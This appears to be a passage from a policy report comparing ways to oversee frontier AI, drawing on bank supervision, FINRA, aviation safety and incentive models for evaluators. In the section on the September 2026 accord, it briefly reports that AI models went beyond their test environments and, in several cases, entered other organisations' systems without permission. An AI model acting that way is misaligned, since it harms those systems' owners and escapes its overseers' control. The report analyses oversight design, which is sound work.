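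These differences could mean that federal examiners were too strict or that state examiners were too lenient. Leniency seems more likely. The gap was larger in states where more banks failed, and a bank with a gap one standard deviation larger was about 40% more likely to end up on the list of problem banks. The researchers also found no sign that federal examinations slowed the growth of lending. They acknowledged that none of this proves that leniency caused the failures.

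State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A typical increase in a state's unemployment widened the gap by about 50%. Examiners were also more lenient in states that spent less of their budget on training. They were stricter in places where more of them later moved into finance, and the evidence did not support the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job. State officials may instead be more lenient because they hear more from people who would lose jobs or loans if a local bank had to cut back. That would give them a higher b in the formula for blame.

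The study also compared alternating supervision with joint supervision. Before the rotation began, both supervisors oversaw each bank at the same time. Once they started alternating, the banks' ratings improved relative to similar banks outside the scheme, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. The researchers assume that the stricter supervisor had prevailed under joint supervision, which makes that system similar to a rule requiring both to agree. Under rotation, each supervisor decided alone until the next examination. This saved the banks some paperwork, but it averaged the two supervisors' standards instead of combining their checks.

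### Banks that chose the Office of Thrift Supervision

American banks can also choose their main regulator by choosing a type of charter. This works like an any-may-approve rule, because a bank needs only one regulator willing to charter it. Before 2011 one option was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw thrifts, savings institutions that specialise in home loans.

Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) shortly before the financial crisis. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* reported that the company planned to move $88.9 billion of assets to a regulator some considered more tolerant. The OTS announced its approval in *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007). According to Agarwal and colleagues, who cite the official inquiry into the crisis, one of Countrywide's existing regulators had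 been looking harder at its property appraisals, and another disliked its "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little that their debt could grow.

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, projects are assigned at random to one of two reviewers, whereas Countrywide could choose the one it preferred. Choice also gives regulators a reason to keep companies happy, especially if the companies fund them. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, told a Senate hearing that the thrift Washington Mutual supplied 12–15% of the OTS's budget. The agency's director had called Washington Mutual's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email.

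Washington Mutual had a second regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured its deposits and could examine it or take enforcement action if the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) did not. The FDIC had more reason to be strict than the OTS, because the thrift had about $300 billion in assets and the insurance fund held only about $45 billion.

The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) explains why this backup failed. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC needed the OTS's permission to look at information inside the bank. To get permission, the FDIC had to show that the bank was very risky, but it needed that information to assess the risk. The OTS resisted, arguing that the FDIC could rely on the OTS's work. It eventually let the FDIC in but limited the FDIC's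 review of home loan files.

The agencies also disagreed about the bank's rating. In 2008 the FDIC wanted to lower it from 3 to 4, but the OTS didn't agree until September 18, a week before it closed the bank. The FDIC could have acted on its own, but the number of procedural steps deterred it. The OTS itself had found problems with the bank's lending for years, so better information alone might not have led it to act sooner.

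Overlapping responsibilities also made it easier to shift blame. Washington Mutual sold many of its risky loans to investors. In a 2008 email that Levin quoted, an OTS examiner wrote that the agency had been satisfied because the bank planned to sell the loans, and that the securities regulator and the Federal Reserve had been "asleep at the switch."

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to *Developments in Banking Law* (2011), the law divided the agency's duties among the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The OCC took over supervision of more than 600 thrifts on July 21, 2011, according to its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2011* (2011). Ting found that a political leader who can take away an agency's job may not need duplicate agencies. Congress took away the OTS's job, but nearly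 two years after Washington Mutual failed.

The OTS's record doesn't prove that letting companies choose their regulator caused the failures, because the OTS oversaw companies that specialised in mortgages, and a housing crash would have hit them hard under any regulator. But its dispute with the FDIC shows that if one agency approves AI models and another can withdraw them, the second needs its own right to test a model and see the developer's records. Otherwise the agency that approved the model, and has a reason to defend that decision, may control the evidence against it.

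### Britain's two financial regulators

Britain divides financial regulation by subject. Since 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has supervised the financial soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has supervised how firms treat customers and behave in markets. New banks face an all-must-agree rule, because they need the PRA's permission and the PRA can give it only if the FCA consents. The PRA can also stop the FCA from taking some actions that would threaten financial stability, so it can sometimes block the FCA's attempt to restrict a bank.

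Dividing work by subject can make a dangerous applicant more likely to be approved without making approval easier for safe ones. Suppose an applicant needs approval from two regulators, each of which approves 80% of safe applicants. If only one regulator is looking for the danger that a particular applicant poses, it approves the applicant with probability 0.1, while the other treats the applicant as safe and approves it with probability 0.8. The applicant then has an 8% chance of winning both approvals, compared with 1% if both regulators were looking for that danger. Safe applicants still need both approvals, so only 64% of them succeed.

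Specialisation has to make up for this. If each specialist approved 90% of safe applicants and only 5% of those dangerous in its own field, the pair would approve 81% of safe applicants and 4.5% of dangerous ones, which is better than a single generalist on both counts. Separate AI regulators for hacking and biological weapons might similarly improve on one general regulator, but only if each was considerably better at its own subject than the general regulator.

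Companies dislike dealing with several regulators even when each has a distinct job. In 2025 the British government announced that it would merge the payment systems regulator mainly into the Financial Conduct Authority, after firms complained about dealing with three regulators. Such complaints show that dividing regulation is expensive for companies, but not whether it prevents enough harm to justify the expense.

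### Who can obstruct an AI model in the United States

No American agency licenses frontier models, but several institutions can obstruct them. The Commerce Department can impose export controls, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A Cato Institute opinion piece cites reports that the commission was investigating OpenAI over a loss of control that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Private lawsuits can also threaten a model. In 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles.

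Any one of these bodies might stop a model, so the American arrangement resembles a rule requiring unanimous approval. If eight bodies each obstructed 5% of safe models and decided independently, 34% of safe models would be obstructed by at least one.

The American system only partly resembles a rule that all reviewers must agree. Under such a rule, every reviewer has to examine the model and approve it, whereas an American agency that does nothing counts as agreeing. A dangerous model could therefore reach the American public because each agency assumed that another was checking it. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6, which would have closed this gap but led to more wrongful refusals.

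The Cato Institute complains that nobody has said which agency is responsible for judging whether developers keep their safety commitments, or what counts as breaking them. It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, expected the government to use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A developer in this position has to satisfy the most worried official without knowing in advance who that is.

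Courts can also protect a developer from an agency. If a judge can overturn a restriction, keeping a model off the market in effect takes the agreement of both the agency and the court. This makes wrongful refusals less likely to last and wrongful approvals more likely. The protection is weak for export controls because Congress exempted those decisions from most of the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies. A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, so the Cato Institute slightly overstates the problem when it argues that a company can't challenge a decision in court if the government doesn't publish its reasons.

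### European and state authorities

The European Union's AI Act makes the European Commission the sole supervisor of frontier models. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Commission can classify a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer then has stricter duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents. It can contest the classification, possibly as far as the EU's highest court. For frontier models, this is closer to a single reviewer with a right of appeal than to either rule for combining reviewers.

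National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with AI, such as software for screening job applicants. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, one country's authority can restrict a product it considers dangerous. If neither the European Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months, the other countries must restrict it too. This resembles a unanimity rule, except that the Commission settles disputes and can therefore overrule a lone objector.

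The same Act also has an any-may-approve rule. Makers of some high-risk products need a certificate from an approved testing organisation, often a private company. They can generally choose which one, and its certificate is valid throughout the EU.

Countries had to decide which agencies would do this work. Novelli and colleagues considered a new AI agency, an existing regulator, or a centre of AI experts inside an existing regulator, and thought the last offered the best balance. They also expected close ties between national and European agencies to make enforcement more uniform. Uniform enforcement is easier for companies to deal with, but authorities that follow the same guidance and share experts are more likely to make the same mistakes.

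A law that New York's governor signed in December 2025 created an office to oversee frontier AI developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. In California, the emergency services office receives incident reports and the attorney general enforces the law. Neither state requires officials to approve a model before its release, so these laws don't fit either rule. They may affect federal decisions mainly by providing independent information about incidents. But because developers usually release one model nationwide, they may have to meet the strictest state's requirements everywhere.

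The study of bank examiners suggests that state officials are gentler with companies that matter to the local economy. If that carries over to AI, California has the most reason to be lenient, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. New York has fewer such jobs to lose and might be stricter. The new office might also inherit the habits of a department whose staff are used to examining banks.

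National borders complicate all of these arrangements. For harms that cross borders, such as hacking, the world's governments together follow something close to an any-may-approve rule, whatever rule each uses at home. If three countries each approved 10% of dangerous models independently, about 27% of those models would get approval from at least one country. The problem is worst for models that anyone can download, because once one country allows the release, other countries can do little to keep the model out.

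## Competing private evaluators and industry-funded regulators

A government agency that blocks a safe AI model keeps its budget, and its officials keep their jobs, however the government divides oversight among its agencies. A private firm that blocked a safe model might lose customers. Several proposals would give some oversight work to private organisations, though mostly for other reasons, such as hiring better engineers. Some would have firms compete for developers' business, while others would create a single regulator that the industry pays for.

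### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a system of competing private evaluators. It argues that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that write their own rules aren't accountable to voters. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was also affiliated with OpenAI at the time, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

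In their system, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome, and it requires every company in the industry to hire one. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors the company and penalises violations. It might, for example, use software to check data from a company's cars for risky driving before anyone crashes.

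Companies can switch regulators, so regulators compete on price and efficiency. They aren't supposed to compete by lowering safety standards, because a regulator that misses the government's safety target can lose its licence. If one regulator takes three months to check an AI model and another does it equally well in three weeks, companies will move to the faster one, so regulators have a financial reason to avoid needless delay.

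But a correct refusal can annoy a developer just as much as a mistaken one, so competition penalises both. Only the threat to the licence pushes the other way. Suppose a private regulator has n equally profitable customers. If it refuses a model, the developer leaves with probability s, and the regulator loses one customer. If it approves a dangerous model, the government discovers the mistake with probability d and revokes the licence, and the regulator loses all n. A regulator that cared only about profit would approve a model when p × d × n < s, which works out as:

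p < s / (d × n)

If half of developers leave after a refusal (s = 0.5), the regulator would approve models up to these chances of danger:

| Number of customers | Government discovers half of wrongful approvals | Government discovers a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | Approves everything |

The fair threshold in the earlier examples was 10%. A regulator with ten customers and a vigilant government would match it, but only by coincidence. If developers couldn't leave, its threshold would be zero, and it would refuse any model that carried any risk.

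Frontier AI is closest to the bottom row, since only a few companies build such models. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. They suggest capping a dominant regulator's market share or making it easier for companies to switch regulators. But easier switching also makes regulators more lenient. Raising s from 0.5 to 1 doubles every threshold in the table. They also suggest letting regulators operate in many countries, with a licence from each, which would give them more customers and more licences to lose.

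The other weak point is detecting lax regulators. A government can count car accidents, or check a random sample of a bank's transactions for money laundering. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to report rivals that cheat. None of this works well for catastrophes, which happen too rarely to show how well a regulator is doing. The government would have to test the regulators' work directly, for example by attacking software that a regulator had passed as secure. Without such checks, companies that can choose their regulator may look for the most tolerant one, as Countrywide arguably did when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision.

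The government can also set targets for benefits. One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is a minimum level of access to credit, which a bank's private regulator would have to maintain. A similar target for AI could penalise slow decisions directly, without relying on developers to switch regulators.

After a disaster, blame would fall first on the private regulator and then on the officials who licensed it. Hadfield and Clark warn that politicians might then start dictating details the system was supposed to leave to private regulators. Officials would also have a reason to tighten the required outcomes, and they would lose little if the new targets were too strict. This imbalance would affect how they set targets and grant licences, even though they no longer judged individual models.

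### How FINRA works

No country regulates frontier AI through a market like this. Most of the American proposals of 2026 instead follow the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry funds it to set and enforce the industry's rules under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

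Most brokers can't choose another regulator, because FINRA membership is practically indispensable. FINRA's rules have the force of law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that the SEC can add to those rules or delete parts of them, and that a firm punished by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 22 to 25 seats, according to its *Election Notice* (2026). Ten are for the industry, one for the chief executive and the rest for members of the public, who numbered 12 when Thomas wrote in July. The industry pays for FINRA's work, but FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it can spend them (FINRA, 2026). This weakens any incentive to raise money by fining firms.

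The public majority on FINRA's board grew out of a 1996 SEC finding that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that the traders it was meant to police had too much influence over it. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported that in November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry members would outnumber public ones by one or two. FINRA argued that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that SEC oversight and independent hearings would still protect the public.

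FINRA is also reconsidering how it investigates firms. In June two outside experts gave it 24 recommendations, including that it narrow its demands for information. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* noted that the recommendations would address many of the firms' longstanding complaints. Such changes might correct excessive strictness or show that the industry is gaining influence, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

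FINRA's record is only a rough guide to AI oversight. It examines firms and disciplines brokers, but it doesn't certify that an investment is safe before anyone can buy it. Its history is therefore better evidence about industry influence than about how such a body would weigh the risk of allowing a dangerous product against the harm of delaying one.

### Hassabis's standards body and the White House plan

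Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June. The best-known version came on July 14 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for a standards body funded mostly by industry, with federal oversight and a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source AI.

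The body would decide which models count as frontier models by setting thresholds on a series of tests. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests for hacking, biological threats and deception, perhaps updating them every three months. It would eventually write secret tests of its own, so developers couldn't train their models to pass. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

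While the body's approval was voluntary, a developer could release a model without it, so the developer would probably take most of the blame for a disaster. Once approval became compulsory, the body and its federal supervisor would share that blame. A wrongful refusal would cost the developer money, but the body would lose nothing directly because the developer could not switch to another evaluator. Rival developers, who also help to fund the body, might gain from the refusal.

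The proposal was popular in the industry. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the proposal's supporters. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The story, which Claims Journal ran as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), described an independent regulator that would check models' safety with input from the industry.

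The regulator would report to the SEC. According to Thomas, Congress has also used self-regulatory organisations for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. These examples suggest that, contrary to Fortune (2026), the SEC is not the only federal agency with explicit authority to supervise such organisations. Thomas thought the SEC lacked the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge hacking or biological risks, and preferred to build a supervisor around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

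The board of a regulator of this kind could have less reason to fear for their jobs. Thomas wrote that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, but could not remove the board of a private body. Under Thomas's proposal, only the board could dismiss its own members. They could then approve a model that later proved dangerous, or refuse one that the White House wanted released, without being fired by a politician. The supervisor's leaders would not have this protection.

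Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed body to be operating by the end of 2026. By early December, neither Congress nor the White House had created it or adopted the Bessent plan.

### Amodei's aviation-style agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a public agency to have the final say. He compared frontier models to aircraft and used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example. According to The Decoder, qualified outside organisations would have to test each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The agency could then block a model or withdraw it from the market.

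Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted Amodei's proposal with Hassabis's plan because Amodei's agency could block releases from its first day. OpenAI's proposal did not go as far as either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not stop a release.

Amodei's agency would be the most exposed to blame for a wrongful approval because its responsibility would be the clearest. Its officials would lose nothing directly from a wrongful refusal, and developers that needed its approval again might not complain about one. The agency might also be slow to withdraw a model it had approved.

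Outside testers might spread the blame, because an official could say that a qualified organisation had passed the model. The FAA could say the same when it relied on Boeing's own employees to check much of the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Hadfield and Clark call the FAA's oversight badly underfunded, and note that government inspectors had reported the problem before the crashes. A public agency that relies on private testers, including one in a regulatory market, needs enough staff to check their work.

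Congress had not created an agency like this by December. In October it was considering the FRONTIER Act, a narrower measure that includes independent evaluation and rules for how companies manage risk.

### The September accord on self-policing

On September 29, 2026, the White House took a much lighter approach when President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents of their models reaching beyond their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that in four of Anthropic's cases, a model had got into other organisations' systems without permission.

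The accord has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and stops them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord created no legal duties, although, according to its text, turning the steps into law might make sense "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it and promised to name an overseer. On October 4 he announced a task force of senior officials, which has until about the start of February 2027 to report on AI's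 risks and opportunities.

Under the accord, developers still decide when to release their own models, so they are the obvious ones to blame for a disaster. They also bear much of the loss from holding back a safe model, so they are unlikely to be too cautious. The greater danger is that they will be too lenient, because limited liability limits how much their shareholders can lose.

The outside auditors do little to change this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A strict auditor risks losing work if companies can choose and pay their own auditors, and even a damning report can't block a release. Auditors can still come under scrutiny after something goes wrong. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reported that the Federal Trade Commission planned to demand testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit evaluator that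 had audited several of the recent incidents.

Trump also predicted that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a reason to expose each other's mistakes and know where to look for them. But companies that set standards together can also agree to treat each other leniently or to slow development. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) noted that plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating the pace of development.

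### Credit ratings before 2008

Critics of industry funding often point to credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid these agencies to rate them, and could switch to a more generous one. Many top-rated securities later collapsed in value. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Vinh Nguyen was previously the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi advised the US standards agency on AI.

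Hadfield and Clark reply that the rating agencies had no formal government oversight and that the law deliberately shielded them from liability for their mistakes. In the formula for private regulators, d was close to zero, so any profitable customer was worth keeping. A licence that the government could actually revoke would change that. The comparison is therefore a stronger objection to the accord, which doesn't require auditors to be licensed, than to regulatory markets.

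A single body like FINRA avoids this problem because developers can't switch to a more lenient one. But this means they can't punish needless delay by leaving either. The body also depends on the industry as a whole, which might press for a smaller budget or friendlier board members. FINRA's main safeguard has been the majority of public members on its board, which it now wants to give up.

Thomas suggests stronger safeguards for an AI oversight body. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and any new independent member would need majority support from both groups. A charge on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. This would make it harder for any one developer to threaten the budget. A developer that was wrongly refused would also have less influence over the body.

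### The advantage to established companies

Self-regulation can also help established companies against newcomers. AI Central argues that the accord's signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress turned the accord into law, smaller competitors would have to build these from scratch. The blog reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had described the leading developers' safety campaign as a "moat" against competitors.

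Some brokers suspect something similar at FINRA. In 2025 it brought 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions than in 2024, but its actions against small firms rose by 27% to 103, according to The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System*. One year's figures can't show whether FINRA treated small firms unfairly or whether those firms broke more rules.

Hassabis's plan would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most start-ups but not one that is about to catch up with the leaders. Thomas warns that established companies would want to set the boundary to suit themselves, so he would leave that decision to the government supervisor. He would also make start-ups that train very large models full members, who can vote for the industry's board members. Developers would still judge their competitors, and would have less to fear from a wrongful refusal than the public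 does.

### Growing government control and the constitution

The Cato Institute doubts that a private regulator would stay private. Congress gave stock exchanges broad authority over themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC soon afterwards, compared the government's powers to a loaded shotgun behind the door, which he hoped it would never need. But the exchanges' supervision had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules and disciplinary decisions. The institute accepts that some of this added control was justified.

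The trend may be continuing. On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of stock-market trading that FINRA and the exchanges run together. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC's reason was that a system with 29 owners had become difficult to administer. In AI oversight, each similar takeover would make officials more directly responsible for a model's release and expose them to the blame that a private regulator was supposed to take.

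The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. Courts generally allow private organisations to help with regulation only if public officials keep the final authority. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track process. It found that FINRA probably could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the case. If a private AI body could keep a model off the market, the model's developer could make a similar argument.

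These legal protections mainly help developers, who can demand that officials review a refusal. A member of the public who might be harmed by an approval usually can't demand a review of it. A private body that expected officials to overturn its refusals might also become more willing to approve systems.

The Cato Institute would divide the work to limit both problems. Private bodies would specialise in dangers such as hacking or biological weapons, each under a federal agency that already handles the subject. They could test models and recommend improvements, but either only the government could suspend a release, or it would have to review any suspension promptly. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. The bodies would audit one another's work, and published results would show which were too permissive and which too restrictive. Publishing these results bears most directly on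 over-caution, because it would give evaluators a reason to fear a reputation for needless refusals. However, somebody would have to work out which refusals were needless, which is difficult when nobody has used the model.

### Separating standards from testing

Nguyen and colleagues would limit industry influence differently, by separating three jobs that Hassabis's body would largely combine. One organisation, with no funding from AI companies, would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons. Evaluation would be organised and funded separately from the other two jobs.

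A developer that paid for the testing equipment would then have no financial hold over the people who set the passing standard. The separation should also make evaluators less afraid of blame. An evaluator who followed somebody else's published standard could defend an approval even if the model later proved dangerous, whereas officials in June 2026 had no written standard to cite.

The people who wrote the standard would then be the most likely to be blamed, so they might protect themselves by making it too strict. With no industry funding, they would lose little by doing so. But they would be setting one rule for all developers, in public. Developers could challenge an excessive requirement before any of their own models was waiting for approval, and one company's objections would be less likely to look like a request for special treatment.

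## Mandates that reward finding risks

Even a good safety standard depends on someone finding out what a model can do. If the officials who look for dangers also decide on releases, they have a reason not to look too hard. Before they approve a model, an ambiguous result forces them either to refuse it or to approve it with a possible danger on record. After they approve it, they have their earlier decision to defend.

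One remedy is to assign the search for risks to people who are rewarded for finding them and have no say over releases. They can report a danger without deciding whether it is serious enough to keep a model off the market. This separation does less for the official who makes that decision, because having someone else's warning on file may make them fear blame even more.

### Accident investigators and confidential reports in aviation

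The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft and licenses pilots. A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It states the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order them. The board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. A 1974 law made the board fully independent, because investigators might have to criticise the department's rules.

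Nobody can use the board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The transportation secretary must say within 90 days whether the department will follow each recommendation the board makes to it and, if not, why. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That rate shows influence but doesn't measure how many accidents the board prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control were also improving.

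Separating the investigator from the regulator can guard against over-caution, as a dispute over child seats on planes shows. After a 1989 crash in Sioux City, Iowa, killed a child travelling without a seat, the NTSB urged the FAA to require seats and restraints for the youngest passengers. The FAA decided against it in 2005, reasoning that the price of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive instead, and that more people would die on the roads than the rule would save in the air. The NTSB could press its case without working out the remedy's drawbacks, because that was the FAA's job.

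Investigators usually start work after a crash, so aviation also has a way to learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

The FAA then invited pilots to report such incidents, but many didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA promises not to use them to punish anyone, except when they concern crimes or accidents. A pilot who breaks a rule and files a report within 10 days can also avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the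 violation. This protection covers only inadvertent violations that involve no crime or accident and don't show the pilot to be unfit to fly. Pilots with another violation on record in the previous five years don't qualify.

Air traffic controllers in Denmark used to risk punishment for mistakes they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. According to the Danish aviation specialist Peter Nørbjerg, reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980. Flying in Denmark can't have become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so most of these reports must describe events that controllers would once have kept to themselves. The increase is good evidence that protection brings problems to light, but it doesn't measure how many accidents protection prevents.

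### Paying private regulators for catching unsafe companies

Pilots who report their mistakes get protection, but a government could also pay people to find risks. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways to pay private regulators in a regulatory market like the one Hadfield and Clark proposed.

The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing, which costs 1 and catches an unsafe company with a fixed probability. A regulator that doesn't invest catches no unsafe companies. Companies see whether their regulator invested, then decide whether to take safety precautions. Skipping precautions makes a company faster but risks a disaster. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows the company to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, regulators and companies copy their more successful peers.

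Under the first scheme, a "bounty", the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Under the second, which the paper calls a "vigilant" incentive, it always pays the regulator unless the regulator misses an unsafe company. The table shows what regulators earn if the payment is 1.2 and companies take precautions only when they face good testing:

| Scheme | Regulator that invests in testing | Regulator that doesn't |
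|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good testing deters companies from being unsafe. A regulator that invests in it has nobody to catch, so it earns nothing and stops investing. Companies notice and go back to skipping precautions. The vigilant payment rewards deterrence, so more regulators keep investing. But if companies become safe no matter which regulator tests them, a regulator can stop investing and still collect the full 1.2. Some do, and unsafe behaviour can then return.

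With the paper's other settings, the best detection rate was about 60%. Too many companies gambled at lower rates, while at higher rates regulators deterred companies from taking risks that would have benefited society, which the paper calls overregulation. Paying regulators too generously also caused overregulation.

The warning about overregulation depends heavily on an assumption about who suffers in a disaster. In the basic model, the company loses its prize but nobody else is hurt. If skipping precautions makes development four times as fast, society gains on average from skipping them as long as the chance of disaster is below 75%. In a language-model example, Bova and colleagues assume an average risk of around 50% and a fourfold gain in speed, and conclude that a regulatory market would mostly overregulate. When they add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of getting the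 technology sooner, the market does much better. Once that harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern. The version that includes harm to outsiders is more realistic for an AI system that might help criminals shut down hospitals.

The model also leaves out false alarms, since its regulators never accuse a safe company. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a bounty could tempt real regulators to invent or exaggerate dangers. The vigilant payment has a similar weakness, because a regulator that loses money for a miss but not for a false alarm would do best to call every company unsafe.

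### How to score a warning

Suppose a tester earns R for each warning that proves right and pays a fine of F for each one that proves wrong. If p is the chance that a model is dangerous, warning about it is profitable when pR > (1 − p)F, which works out as:

p > F / (R + F)

Without a fine, the tester profits from warning about any model with even a tiny chance of being dangerous. If the reward R is nine times the fine F, the tester warns when that chance is above 10%, which was the fair threshold in the earlier examples. But whoever sets the fine has to know how the harm compares with the benefit. The official who receives a warning also learns only that the tester puts the chance above 10%, which could mean 11% or 90%.

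A scoring rule avoids both problems by asking the tester for a probability. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one for weather forecasts in 1950. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the penalties are:

| Reported chance of danger | Penalty if dangerous | Penalty if safe | Average penalty |
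|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If the tester reports q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The tester can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so an honest estimate minimizes the average penalty. Exaggerating a risk to be safe increases the average penalty, and so does playing it down to please a developer. The tester doesn't need to weigh harm against benefit, because the official who decides on the release does that and sets the threshold.

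Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, but catastrophes are too rare for testers to do the same. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, a tester who reports zero raises the average penalty by only 0.000001. Suppose one tester puts the chance at 0.1% per release and another at 1%. Even if the second is right, there is a 61% chance that 50 releases will pass without a catastrophe, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the first is right. A warning that leads officials to block a model can't be scored either, because the model is never released.

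A government could instead score predictions about frequent, near-term events. For example, a tester who reports a dangerous ability could estimate the chance that a second team will reproduce the finding within two weeks. Testers could also predict whether anyone will get past a model's safeguards within a month, or whether the next model will pass a particular test.

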